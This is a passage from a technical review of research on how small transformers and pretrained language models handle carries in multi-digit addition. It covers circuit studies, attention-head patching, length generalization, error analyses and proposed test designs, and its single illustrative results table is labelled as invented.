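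He says in his summary that all the parts of the algorithm were in place at the halfway point, but his detailed analysis is more cautious. In the three unfamiliar columns, the model did not clearly separate sums that reached 10 from those that didn't, and the final neurons had no clear role in carrying. The score is also less impressive than it seems, because a model that added the digits in all six columns correctly but never carried into the unfamiliar ones would, by simple counting, get about 17% of random sums with totals of at most six digits right. At its best, this model may have learned where to look for the digits in the unfamiliar columns without learning to carry there.

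The padding is a likely reason for the later decline. In every training sum, the three highest columns contained only zeros, and the correct answer there was always 0. Any ability to add in those columns was a by-product of learning the lower ones, and a model could lose it without increasing its training loss. A similar process could explain why accuracy on long sums rose and fell in the experiments of Zhou, Alon and colleagues while accuracy on short sums stayed the same.

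With further training on three columns, the model improved on those columns and got worse on the other three, so at least some of what it had learned was specific to position. This counts against a simple version of the procedure view, in which the model uses one rule for every column, because the extra training should then have preserved the rule for the other three.

Kruthoff greatly improved the model's accuracy on six-digit sums by adding 100 random ones to the roughly 150,000 three-digit sums in the training data. The resulting model got 93% of six-digit test sums right. A hundred sums are surely too few to learn addition from scratch, so the model probably extended what it had learned from three-digit sums, as Kruthoff suggests.

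Inside this model, the attention patterns matched all six columns more clearly than before, and the second layer again distinguished sums that needed a carry from those that did not. The general plan was the same, but different parts of the model did some of the work. When Kruthoff switched off the final neurons, accuracy fell on sums without carries, while carries into the three highest columns still worked. This was almost the reverse of what he had seen in the three-digit models. A head in the first layer also seemed important for carrying into those columns.

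These results do not show length generalization, because the training data now included six-digit sums. They are also weak evidence about long carry chains. Among 100 random six-digit sums, only one or two would have a carry that passes through two or more columns whose digits sum to 9, and such sums would be just as rare in a random test. The model could therefore have reached 93% accuracy with a fairly short lookahead.

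In another experiment, Kruthoff took the three-digit model from the halfway point and trained it briefly on 500 six-digit sums. It then got 94% of six-digit sums and 97% of three-digit sums right. The overall size of its weights changed by only 0.2%, which he takes as a sign that it needed little adjustment. That measure is rather crude, since individual weights can change considerably while their overall size stays the same. The speed of the improvement is better evidence that the model already had useful parts.

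Including a few long sums in the training data worked much less well for models that write one digit at a time, as Zhou and colleagues' models that extrapolate to longer sums do. Even with 500 six-digit sums in training, such a model reached only 59% accuracy on six-digit sums and got worse at three-digit ones. Some of its internal structures extended to the longer numbers, but Kruthoff did not examine them in detail.

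### Matching examples when patching a carry

The choice of examples can strongly affect whether patching reveals a carry. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) demonstrate this with multiplication in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. With spaces between digits, the best model got 89% of the products right, compared with 1% without spaces. The space before each answer digit gave the model a position where it could prepare that digit.

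Carries in multiplication can exceed 1, and in these products they reached 30. In one test, the researchers took products with a carry of 10 into a column and copied in the internal state from products with a carry of 5. For each product, they chose a source whose column total before the carry was as close as possible, and usually identical. The answer digit then changed as predicted in 85–95% of cases. When they instead copied in the average state of all the products with a carry of 5, without matching the totals, the success rate was about 10%, the rate expected from guessing a digit.

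Matching the pair sums matters because the copied state may contain more than the carry. Suppose a column has a pair sum of 6 and no incoming carry, so its digit is 6. A researcher copies in the state from another sum where a carry does arrive, expecting the digit to become 7. If the pair sum there is 3, the copied state may already contain the result 4, in which case the model will write a 4. The test would count as a failure even though the carry was copied too. If the pair sum there is also 6, the digit becomes 7.

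The 85–95% figure shows the value of matching, but it overstates the evidence that the model uses a carry, because it comes from patching every layer, including the last, where the copied state determines the answer whatever it contains. Patching before the last layer is a fairer test because the model can still use the rest of the input. In that test, the digit in one middle column changed as predicted in up to 84% of cases. With patching at the same point, the digit in the next column up did so in only 15% of cases, apparently because the model first computes that carry at a neighbouring position.

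Matching the column totals of two examples also creates an ambiguity, because copying the carry and copying the finished result then produce the same digit. In the addition example, a 7 could mean that the state holds a carry of 1 or the answer 7. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs of examples with different totals could distinguish the two. If the state were copied from an example with a column total of 3 into one with a total of 6, a state that held only the carry would give 7, while one that held the finished result would give 4. A convincing experiment needs both kinds of pairs. All of theirs used four-digit numbers.

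A state that passes both tests might still deliver a carry to only one digit, without affecting the next carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that no study of addition in large language models has found a representation that both changes the right digits and updates the resulting carry. When Quirke and colleagues patched a carry in small models, only the one digit that depended on it changed. A stronger test would insert a single carry into 555 + 444, from the earlier example, and check that the model itself computes the changes in the higher columns.

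## Carry circuits in pretrained language models

Unlike the small adders of the previous section, a pretrained language model learns to predict general text, and it normally writes sums in forward order without index hints. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that ChatGPT 4, when asked directly for 633331 + 266667, is likely to give 900,000 or another number starting with 9. The correct answer is 899,998. The four middle columns each sum to 9, so they would pass along a carry, but the units digits sum to only 8, so no carry starts.

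### Pairs of sums that differ in one carry

Wang and colleagues tested three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on pairs of addition problems. Both problems in a pair have the same run of columns whose digits add to 9, but a carry enters the run in only one of them. For example, 13337 + 16663 is 30000, while 13337 + 16662 is 29999. They use d for the distance from the leading digit to the column that determines whether that digit receives a carry. At d = 1, this is the next column to the right. At d = 4, as in the example, three columns that add to 9 lie in between.

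| Model | d = 1, carry | d = 1, no carry | d = 4, carry | d = 4, no carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 98% | 30% | 80% |
| Llama2-7B | 91% | 98% | 48% | 44% |
| Gemma-7B | 99% | 99% | 81% | 37% |

A model that can't tell the two sums in a pair apart will add a carry equally often in both. If it does so 30% of the time, it gets 30% of the sums with a carry right and 70% of those without. The two figures add up to 100 however strongly the model leans towards one answer. At d = 4, they add up to 110 for Mistral-7B, 92 for Llama2-7B and 118 for Gemma-7B, so all three models are mostly guessing. (Other mistakes lower the total, so the models may distinguish the sums slightly better than these figures suggest.)

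The pairs matter most for Gemma-7B. Much of its 81% accuracy on sums with a carry comes from a tendency to carry, which also causes errors on the sums where no carry arrives. An ordinary hard-carry test would miss this tendency, and the 81% would look like skill.

### Heads that fetch the next column

To find the parts responsible, Wang and colleagues patched one attention head at a time. They ran a model on a sum without a carry. For one digit in the deciding column, they replaced the information the head could retrieve with the corresponding information from another sum, chosen so that the column would now reach 10. Then they measured how much this raised the probability of the leading digit that a carry would produce.

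In Mistral-7B, patching the most influential head raised this probability by 52 percentage points at d = 1, but by only 2 points at d = 2. In Llama2-7B, the increases were about 32 and 4 points. Different heads had the most influence at different distances. In Mistral-7B, the most influential heads were in layers 17 and 20 for d = 1, and in layers 3 and 15 for d = 2. Adding other digits before and after the chain did not much change which heads had the most influence or how large the effect was.

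Wang and colleagues conclude that each head processes carries of a particular length. Such a model would have only a bounded approximation of the carry algorithm, because it would need another head for every extra column. But the heads for longer distances have an effect of only 2 points, so they can hardly be considered a working part of an adder.

The heads for d = 1 seem to deliver digits rather than a finished carry. In one version of the experiment, neither sum had a carry, but the copied digit and the digit it joined added up to 10 or more, as when the 5 in 31 + 25 replaces the 1 in 36 + 21. Similar heads still stood out. If they had delivered a carry that the model had already computed, copying from a sum without a carry should have made no difference. Some later part of the model therefore probably works out whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.

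The attention patterns fit this account. When a model is about to write a digit, these heads attend to the two digits in the next column to the right, and they shift one column right with each new digit. Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder moved its attention in the same way. For larger d, Wang and colleagues found that the heads spread their attention unevenly over the number, with no regular pattern.

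The researchers also switched off the attention that the two most influential heads paid to the deciding column. At d = 1, Gemma-7B's accuracy on sums with a carry fell from 99.3% to 1.5%. Nearly all the changed answers were off only by the missing carry, so the model could still add digits. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 97%. Mistral-7B still got 35% of its answers right after the same change to its own top two heads, so other parts of that model probably help deliver the carry.

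### Telling the model where the carries are

Poorly directed attention explains some of the failure on longer chains. When Wang and colleagues increased the selected heads' attention to the deciding column, accuracy at d = 4 rose from 30% to 42% in Mistral-7B and from 81% to 93% in Gemma-7B. At d = 10, the gains were only 1 and 6 points. The researchers infer that information about the carry has largely disappeared by then, so redirecting attention helps little. They report these gains only for sums that have a carry, so part of the improvement could come from making the models more likely to carry whether or not the sum requires it.

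They then applied the method to every digit of random sums. Before the model wrote each digit, a separate program computed from the two numbers whether a carry would arrive. If so, the program increased the model's attention to the column where the carry started. If not, it switched off the attention that normally brings in a carry from the next column. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 3% to 38% on 20-digit sums and from 48% to 72% on 10-digit sums.

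In this experiment, the program finds the carries, which a carry algorithm would have to do itself. The result shows that Mistral-7B can use a carry that the program has found, and that failing to find carries accounts for many of its errors at 20 digits. It doesn't show that the intervention activated a carry algorithm already present in the model. Even with the program's help, accuracy at 60 digits was only 0.2%, partly because the model often added digits from different columns.

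### A head that finds the deciding column

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, produced a better mechanism. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a smaller model, on a million sums for each maximum chain length they tried. In each set, 30% of the sums had a chain with a carry, 30% had a chain without one, and 40% were random sums of up to 80 digits. Including equal numbers of chains with and without a carry ruled out the shortcut of always carrying after several 9s.

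After this training, one head, which Wang and colleagues call the Target Head, attended directly to the column that decides the carry, however many columns summing to 9 came before it. In 233331 + 366671, for example, it concentrated on the 7 in the tens column, where 3 + 7 starts the carry. A second head, the Detection Head, acts earlier, while the model is processing the question, and moves information about each digit of the first number to the matching digit of the second. The researchers suggest that this lets the model compare each pair sum with 9 and direct the Target Head to the right column. When they switched off the Detection Head, the Target Head's attention pattern broke down.

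Switching off either head affected only the longer chains. These are the accuracies on sums with a carry for the model trained on chains up to d = 10:

| Part switched off | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Detection Head | 100% | 100% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Target Head | 100% | 100% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Random heads | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 90.5% |

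The original mechanism still handled chains up to d = 2, and the new heads handled those with larger d. Without the new heads, accuracy fell to about half, as expected from guessing with even odds. Wang and colleagues found a similar pair of heads in a fine-tuned Llama2-7B.

This is the selection step that Quirke and colleagues could not show in their small models, and it resembles the memory-unit lookup, which has no limit on chain length. Nevertheless, the fine-tuned model failed on chains only slightly longer than those in its training. Its accuracy dropped sharply on chains longer than d = 10, and at d = 12 no head had a significant effect. Training also included random sums of up to 80 digits, so the length of the numbers is probably not the main cause.

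A head can therefore appear to follow a length-independent rule at the trained lengths and still be part of an approximation that works only up to a certain length. The model may have learned to find the deciding column separately for each distance, or it may have learned a general rule that its attention cannot apply at longer distances. Wang and colleagues suggest that it failed to form suitable heads for longer chains, which doesn't settle which of the two it learned.

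### One column of lookahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann suggest that language models without fine-tuning add from left to right with a lookahead of one column. In their account, the model predicts the carry into a column by adding only the digits in the next column to the right. This sum determines the carry unless it is 9, in which case the model chooses at random between a carry and no carry.

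The rule predicts where errors should occur in three-digit sums. Mistral-7B and two versions of Gemma 2 got the hundreds digit right in 96–100% of cases when the tens digits did not sum to 9. When they did, the models made many more errors:

| Model | Tens sum to 9, carry (246 + 155) | Tens sum to 9, no carry (256 + 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% |

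The errors fall where the rule predicts, but the models are not guessing blindly. If they were, the two figures in each row would add up to about 100, but they add up to between 143 and 174. All three models, Gemma-2-9B most of all, must therefore get some information about the units column.

Gemma-2-9B's overall score supports this. It wrote the correct hundreds digit in 98.8% of 5,000 two-number sums. With random digits, the tens sum to 9 in 10% of cases, and a carry then arrives 45% of the time. Always betting against it gives about 95.5%, the best that any one-column rule can do. (Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% because they give all 19 possible pair sums equal weight, although 9 is the most common.)

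They also tested the rule by adding more numbers at once. Two numbers can produce a carry of only 0 or 1, but four can produce a carry of up to 3, so the next column alone determines the carry less often. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. Here it is 3. The predicted accuracy for the first digit falls from 97.4% with two numbers to 87.8% with four, 66.4% with eight and 54.0% with eleven. The models' accuracy fell at about this rate, and somewhat faster with eight to ten numbers.

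This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction depends as much on random guessing as on the single column of lookahead. When four numbers are added, the units column carries a 1 or a 2 about nine times out of ten. By simple counting, a rule that inspects one column and then picks the likelier carry would get about 95% right instead of 88%. The models did worse than this rule, which could mean that they guess badly or that adding several numbers is difficult for other reasons.

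Llama-3 allows a different test because it writes numbers in tokens of up to three digits. It writes the first three digits of a six-digit answer together, before the rest. Baeumel and colleagues compared carries into the thousands that start in the hundreds with carries that start in the tens and pass through hundreds digits that sum to 9. A version with 70 billion parameters got the thousands digit right 67% of the time for the first kind and 48% for the second. Greater size had evidently not removed the problem, but the test lacked matching sums in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and there is no carry, which would have shown how much the model was guessing.

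Baeumel and colleagues also used probes to find out which digits of the answer a model represents while it writes the hundreds digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, probes could read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well. For the units digit, accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. They take this as evidence that the models don't use the units. But the carry from the units depends only on whether they add up to at least 10, and a model could encode that single bit without representing the units digit of the answer.

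The best evidence for a one-column circuit comes from patching. Earlier work had identified groups of neurons in Gemma-2-9B associated with the hundreds digit and, less prominently, the tens digit, but none for the units. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, where the tens produce no carry, and replaced the activity of the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 with their activity on 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Across 200 such cases, the probability of the original hundreds digit (here 5) fell by about 50 percentage points, and that of the next digit up (here 6) rose by 49.

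The second sum has an 8 in the hundreds place, yet the answer moved towards 6, so the neurons seem to hold the carry, or the pair sum that produces it, rather than an answer digit. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the carry from the next column. The experiment doesn't test whether a carry from the units can reach the hundreds through these neurons, and it covers only three-digit numbers.

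### Two-digit sums without a separate carry

Some models can represent a short number as a single token, and in that case they may not need to carry from column to column at all. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three such models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a as a combination of its size and its position on several circles:

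a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line and the circles together form a kind of helix. Adding a second number means turning each circle further, like moving the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the circle with ten positions starts at 6 and moves on by 9, past 0 to 5. The circle with a hundred positions moves from 36 to 95. That turn already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9, so the model doesn't have to compute a separate carry for the tens.

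Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this helix to the models' internal states. Patching in the fitted version restored the correct answers almost as well as patching in the real states. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, attention heads move the helices for the two addends, a and b, to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later neurons read the answer from it. The researchers suspect that the neurons combine angles through identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step.

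The account does not extend easily to long numbers. One step on a circle with a hundred positions is 3.6 degrees, and each extra digit would make the steps ten times smaller, so any fixed numerical precision would fail once the numbers were long enough. A model could instead split a long number into pieces and use circles for each piece, but it would then need a way to carry between pieces. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that models such as Gemma-2-9B, which read each digit as a separate token, must use additional algorithms.

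Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also seems to answer two-digit sums without the carry method taught in school. Interpretability researchers traced two paths for 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the answer. The other finds the last digit as if from an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95. The estimate has to be accurate enough to rule out 85 and 105, which is how the effect of the carry enters the answer.

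The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 in text that contains no written sum. A journal's volume number can imply its year, and the model used the entry to predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the entry, but it concerns only the last digit.

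A rough estimate could decide most carries in longer numbers too. A carry enters a column when the lower parts of the two numbers add up to at least a power of ten, such as 1,000 for three lower digits. An estimate of this total is enough unless the total is very close to that power of ten, as happens with a run of 9s. An estimate accurate to about 1% can handle a run of roughly one or two 9s, so this method would also be a bounded approximation.

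### Long sums and written steps

Recent models can add much longer numbers than these circuits would suggest. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked four models to add two numbers of equal length without calculators or code. They estimated the length at which each model gets half of its sums right:

| Model | Digits at which accuracy falls to 50% |
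|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 73 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy reached half at 344 digits. Each prompt contained ten sums, so at that length it was writing more than 3,000 digits of answers in one reply. A model that inspected only two lower columns would get about a fifth of random 344-digit sums right, fewer than Gemini did. But one that inspected three would get about 86% right, so Gemini could have reached its accuracy without an unlimited carry.

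Accuracy also fell more steeply with length than it would if every digit had the same independent chance of error. A fixed lookahead can't explain this, just as it couldn't explain the failed runs of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, so something else must become less reliable as the numbers get longer.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a similar weakness in leading models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them added poorly as numbers got longer, although accuracy did not fall at every step. These are all 2025 models, and their successors may do better.

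Hou and colleagues do not compare the same model with and without written reasoning, so we can't tell from their figures how much the reasoning contributed. They class Grok 4 as a reasoning model, and it had the shortest range of the four. Mistral-7B scored 3% on 20-digit sums when it answered directly, but it is also an older and smaller model.

A language model can write out its reasoning and still fail at long addition. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports a pilot test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, wrote out its steps and solved 15% of 15-digit sums and no 20-digit sums. At 20 digits, it nearly always reached the limit of 1,536 tokens before giving an answer.

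The same researchers then had an AI agent write weights for addition directly into this model and a smaller one, without training them. Some of the new layers compute which columns within a limited window create a carry and which pass one on. The agent did this in ten separate sessions and could test its work only on numbers of up to 12 digits. On the final test, all ten versions got every sum right at every length up to 30 digits, without writing out intermediate steps.

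Yet the agent's reports on all ten versions describe a bounded approximation, which can fail when five to eight columns in a row, depending on the version, each sum to 9. The test used 100 sums at each length. A set of 100 random sums of 30-digit numbers has only about a 1% chance of including a carry that passes through even five such columns, so the perfect scores are not evidence against the reported limit.

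When a model writes out its steps, correct answers are even weaker evidence about how it carries internally, because the text can store the carry between forward passes (single runs through the model's layers), as it can when the answer's digits are written in reverse. For example, a model adding 381 + 619 might write "1 + 9 = 10, write 0, carry 1". In the next step, it only has to read that 1 and add it to 8 and 1, so a model with no lookahead could add this way.

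A model that writes out its steps may carry out a procedure that works for numbers of any length, even if it cannot do so in a single pass. But it may also fail on a long written calculation because it miscopies a digit or loses its place, while handling every carry correctly.

Results from models that write out their working are consistent with this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested three versions of a model on several kinds of sums. Accuracy was highest (96.8–100%) when a carry passed through every column and lowest (65.6–73.8%) when the digits suggested carries but did not form a long chain. Long chains are no harder than other sums if each step needs only the carry written just before it. But a model that carried too often would also do best on sums with a carry into every column, so these scores do not prove that the models used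 their written carries correctly.

Researchers could test whether a model uses a written carry by changing it from 1 to 0 and seeing whether the next digit changes. They can't test an explanation this way if it comes after the answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, although they had found a different method inside the model. To study the carry within a single forward pass, researchers have to examine the model as it writes the leading digit, before the text contains any carry for it to read.

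## Whether errors fall on long carry chains

Circuit studies rarely go beyond the trained lengths, so most of the evidence about longer sums comes from models' mistakes. These should fall just above long runs of 9s if a model can follow a carry through only a few 9s, but anywhere if it sometimes reads the wrong digits. Two studies have analysed such mistakes, and their findings seem to conflict.

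### Two error analyses

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models on sums of up to five digits. The models were encoders, which read the whole question and produce all the digits of the answer at once, as Sabbaghi and colleagues' models did. They analysed the errors of one model, which got 57% of random 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures came on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them in neighbouring columns. Above those thresholds, more carries or longer runs of them made no difference.

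Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that their ten models with FIRE made errors on 100-digit sums about as often with a carry as without one. They concluded that carrying is not a major obstacle to adding longer numbers, and gave this as a reason for training on plain random sums.

| | Jelassi and colleagues | Zhou, Alon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Encoder, all digits at once | Decoder, one digit at a time |
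| Digit order | Forward | Reversed, with index hints |
| Training sums | Up to 5 digits | Up to 40 digits |
| Test sums | Random, 20 digits | Random, 100 digits |
| Carries | Almost all failures have three or more, with at least two in a row | Errors about equal with and without a carry |
| Place of errors | Mostly the first two digits | Even on average, though some models had weak spots |
| Wrong digits per wrong answer | Usually a few | One in over 90% of cases, leaving out two failed runs |

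Jelassi and colleagues' model is an encoder, so unlike the other model, it cannot work out a carry from digits it has already written. Carries should therefore cause it more trouble, but neither analysis measures how far a carry had to travel.

### Carries in a row

Long random sums contain so many carries that almost any failure will involve several. By simple counting, only about 7 in 10,000 random 20-digit sums have fewer than three carries, and only about 1.5% have no two carries in neighbouring columns. Nearly all failures would therefore have had at least three carries, including two in neighbouring columns, even if carries did not cause them. Jelassi and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of carries, which is a fairer comparison, but very few of their sums can have had only a few carries.

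A run of carries is also different from a carry chain. In 6666 + 5555, every column adds up to 11, so all four columns would carry even without a carry from the column below. In 4445 + 5555, all four columns carry too, but the top three add up to 9 and carry only because the carry from the units is passed along. A model that checks only the next lower column, and treats a sum of 9 there as no carry, would get 6666 + 5555 right and 4445 + 5555 wrong. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* makes the same distinction for binary numbers.

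In random sums, most columns in a run of carries would produce a carry even without receiving one, as in 6666 + 5555. Of the 55 digit pairs that produce a carry when they receive one, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to 9. A run of eight carries has a 75% chance of including at least one pair that sums to 9, but only a 16% chance of including two such pairs in a row. If a single such pair had often caused an error, accuracy should have fallen as the runs grew longer. It did not, so single pairs probably caused little trouble, but the model could still have failed on longer chains of them without much effect on the plot. The result is therefore compatible with the trouble that Sabbaghi and colleagues' similar model had with long chains.

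Long carry chains probably don't cause most of the failures at 20 digits. One of Jelassi and colleagues' larger designs averaged 98.3% accuracy on 15-digit sums but only 18.2% on 20-digit sums. If long chains were the only cause of errors, accuracy would have dropped only to about 97.7%, because five extra columns add few chances for a long chain.

The input format may be the cause. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw accuracy drop abruptly when their numbers reached 50 digits, the most their format could hold. Padding symbols had separated the two numbers in every training sum, but 50-digit numbers left no room for any. The researchers think the model had learned to rely on the padding. Jelassi and colleagues also padded their numbers to a fixed length, apparently 20 digits, so their longest test sums would have had the same problem.

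The errors in the leading digits don't suggest a problem with carrying either. The leading digit depends on every column below it, but in a random sum, a chain of two or three 9s is about as likely to end there as at almost any other digit. A model with a short lookahead would therefore make errors fairly evenly across the answer.

Jelassi and colleagues also trained models to add each column separately and drop any carry, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Models with absolute position encodings, which had failed to extend ordinary addition to longer numbers, failed on this task too, while models with relative encodings succeeded. So models with absolute encodings, at least, can fail on longer numbers even when the task involves no carries.

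### What random sums leave out

The comparison by Zhou, Alon and colleagues has a different weakness. They tested 1,000 random sums at each length, so their 100-digit test contained 100,000 columns, about half of which received a carry. Most of those carries came from the column directly below:

| 9s the carry passed through | Columns in 1,000 random 100-digit sums |
|---|---|
| None | 45,000 |
| One | 4,500 |
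| Two | 450 |
| Three | 45 |
| Four or more | 5 |

With random digits, a model that lost every carry through four or more 9s would be expected to make only about five extra mistakes in the whole test. This figure is a calculation, not a count from the study. The finding is therefore good evidence that ordinary carries caused no special difficulty, but it can't show whether the models handled long chains.

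The same gap could matter more when a model produces its own training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. They then had it answer 50,000 sums one digit longer, added its answers to the training data without checking them, and repeated the process. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, with no index hints or position encodings.

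With this method, a model that lost carries in long chains would label those sums wrongly and then learn from its own wrong labels. A test on random sums would seldom reveal the problem because long chains are rare. Reversed digit order makes such a mistake less likely, but only a test with long chains could rule it out.

### Failures on long chains

The Neural GPU, an older network that is not a transformer, shows how large this gap can be. It applies the same local operations at every place in the input and repeats them more times for longer inputs, so it has enough steps to move a carry across a long number. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained it on numbers of about 20 digits, and it then got more than 99% of much longer random sums right, counting any wrong digit as a failure.

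Yet the trained networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places in binary, or about 6 in decimal. Carries of these two lengths are about equally rare. A carry has roughly a one in two chance of continuing at each binary place and a one in ten chance at each decimal place, so the odds of either length are about one in a million. This suggests the networks learned to carry about as far as their random training data required.

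Price and colleagues then included sums with long carries in the training data. The networks usually learned to carry across 20 digits, the most that their training numbers allowed, but still failed at 30.

They also trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began failing more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, this was between 7 and 9 digits. Almost all the others, 5.5% of the total, reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. These few networks handled carries much longer than a 20-digit number allows, though they were trained by the same method as the rest. If success were as rare among transformers, a set of ten training runs would have less than an even chance of including a successful one.

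Unusual inputs other than long carries also caused errors. A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers well could calculate 2 × 2 but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network got 38 of the 100 products of single digits wrong when they were padded this way. Networks with different seeds failed on different products, so combining their answers would have removed these errors. But they all failed on long carries, so those failures are less likely to be accidents of training.

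*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) found a similar weakness in transformers at the lengths used in training. The models were trained on one Collatz step, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. They read and wrote numbers in several bases, including 8 and 16.

Tripling a number creates carries of up to 2. In base 8, a digit 5 triples to 15, which is one 8 with 7 left over, so it produces a carry of 1 if no carry comes in and 2 if one does. Gomezjurado Gonzalez calls such digits carry-sensitive. They act like two digits that sum to 9 in decimal addition, and a run of them lets the lowest digit affect the highest.

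In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. The training and test numbers went up to 200,000, and about 84% of numbers in that range have six digits in base 8, so differences in length can hardly explain the decline. But Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not plan this analysis in advance, and she ran it on models with slightly too little training data to reach 90% accuracy. The decline remained with twice as much training data.

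The comparison between bases, which she did plan in advance, is stronger evidence that carries were responsible. In base 6, no digit is carry-sensitive when tripled, and the models reached 90% accuracy with about 400 training numbers, compared with about 6,000 in base 8. When she replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, base 6 lost its advantage, and the easiest bases were 10 and 20, where no digit is carry-sensitive under the new rule.

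With enough training data, the models reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every base. So errors on long chains can disappear at the lengths used in training, as they did in many of the small adders in earlier sections. The study doesn't test numbers longer than those in training, and its task involves one number rather than two.

### What different mistakes would look like

One can work out which errors each kind of model should make. These predictions are inferences from the rules rather than experimental results.

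Suppose a model follows the reversed-order program but occasionally misreads a digit and writes a wrong answer digit. The mistake can spread only from a column with a pair sum of 9 (10% of columns), and it doesn't always spread from those. For example, if no carry came in, the correct digit was 9, and the mistake spreads only if the model wrote 0 instead. If the wrong digits are random and the model reads the column correctly at the next step, about 94% of these mistakes should affect only one digit.

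This fits the finding by Zhou, Alon and colleagues that over 90% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, but that finding fits other explanations almost as well. If a reversed-order model misjudges a carry, the mistake spreads only when the column adds up to 9, so 90% of such errors also stay isolated. A model with a short lookahead fails on chains longer than its lookahead, and 90% of those are too long by only one column, which also produces one wrong digit. The number of wrong digits in random sums is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the errors.

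Other features of the errors would be more useful:

| Cause | Does the column receive a carry? | Pair sums just below the wrong digit | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | Yes or no, about equally | 9 about one time in ten | Any |
| Short lookahead that assumes no carry | Yes | A run of 9s | One too low |
| Short lookahead that guesses | Yes or no, about equally | A run of 9s | One too low or too high |

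(A 9 in place of a 0 counts as one too low.)

The equal split that Zhou, Alon and colleagues found makes it unlikely that most of the errors came from a short lookahead that assumes no carry. A short lookahead that guesses whether there is a carry is still possible, because its errors would also split about equally. Researchers could check this in the answers they already have. If the digits in the next lower place add up to 9 for far more than one in ten of the wrong digits, carrying is probably involved.

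Zhou, Alon and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the errors of the models with FIRE and suggest that the errors may come from random failures of attention. Such failures would produce the pattern in the table's first row, but the researchers do not report the pair sums below the errors.

In forward order, a model with a bounded lookahead of five lower columns should handle a chain of four 9s in a number of any length but fail abruptly at five 9s. The fine-tuned model of Wang and colleagues showed this kind of drop just beyond its longest training chains. Averaging several runs with different limits would make the drop look gradual, so researchers need to examine each run separately.

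### Varying number length and chain length

In random sums, longer numbers tend to have longer carry chains. A better test would vary the two lengths independently. For each combination, researchers would place a run of 9s at a random position and fill the other columns with random pairs that do not sum to 9, so that no second chain interferes.

Each sum would come in two versions, as in the pairs Wang and colleagues used, with a carry entering the run in only one. A model would get credit only if it answered both correctly, so always making the same guess would score zero and guessing at random would score about 25%.

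The following results are invented to show how one might read such a test:

| Model | Number length | Chain of 2 | Chain of 5 | Chain of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 digits | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| A | 100 digits | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| B | 20 digits | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| B | 100 digits | 60% | 61% | 59% |

Model A fails on long carry chains even in 20-digit numbers, so it has learned an approximation that works only for chains up to a limited length. Model B is equally accurate on chains of every length but makes more mistakes in longer numbers, as it would if it sometimes read the neighbouring column. At 100 digits, A would get more ordinary random sums right than B, although B's carry rule is more general.

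A model could also fail only on long carry chains in long numbers. Researchers would then need to examine its attention to tell whether it had learned a rule that handles carries only up to a certain length or whether its attention was too imprecise over long distances.

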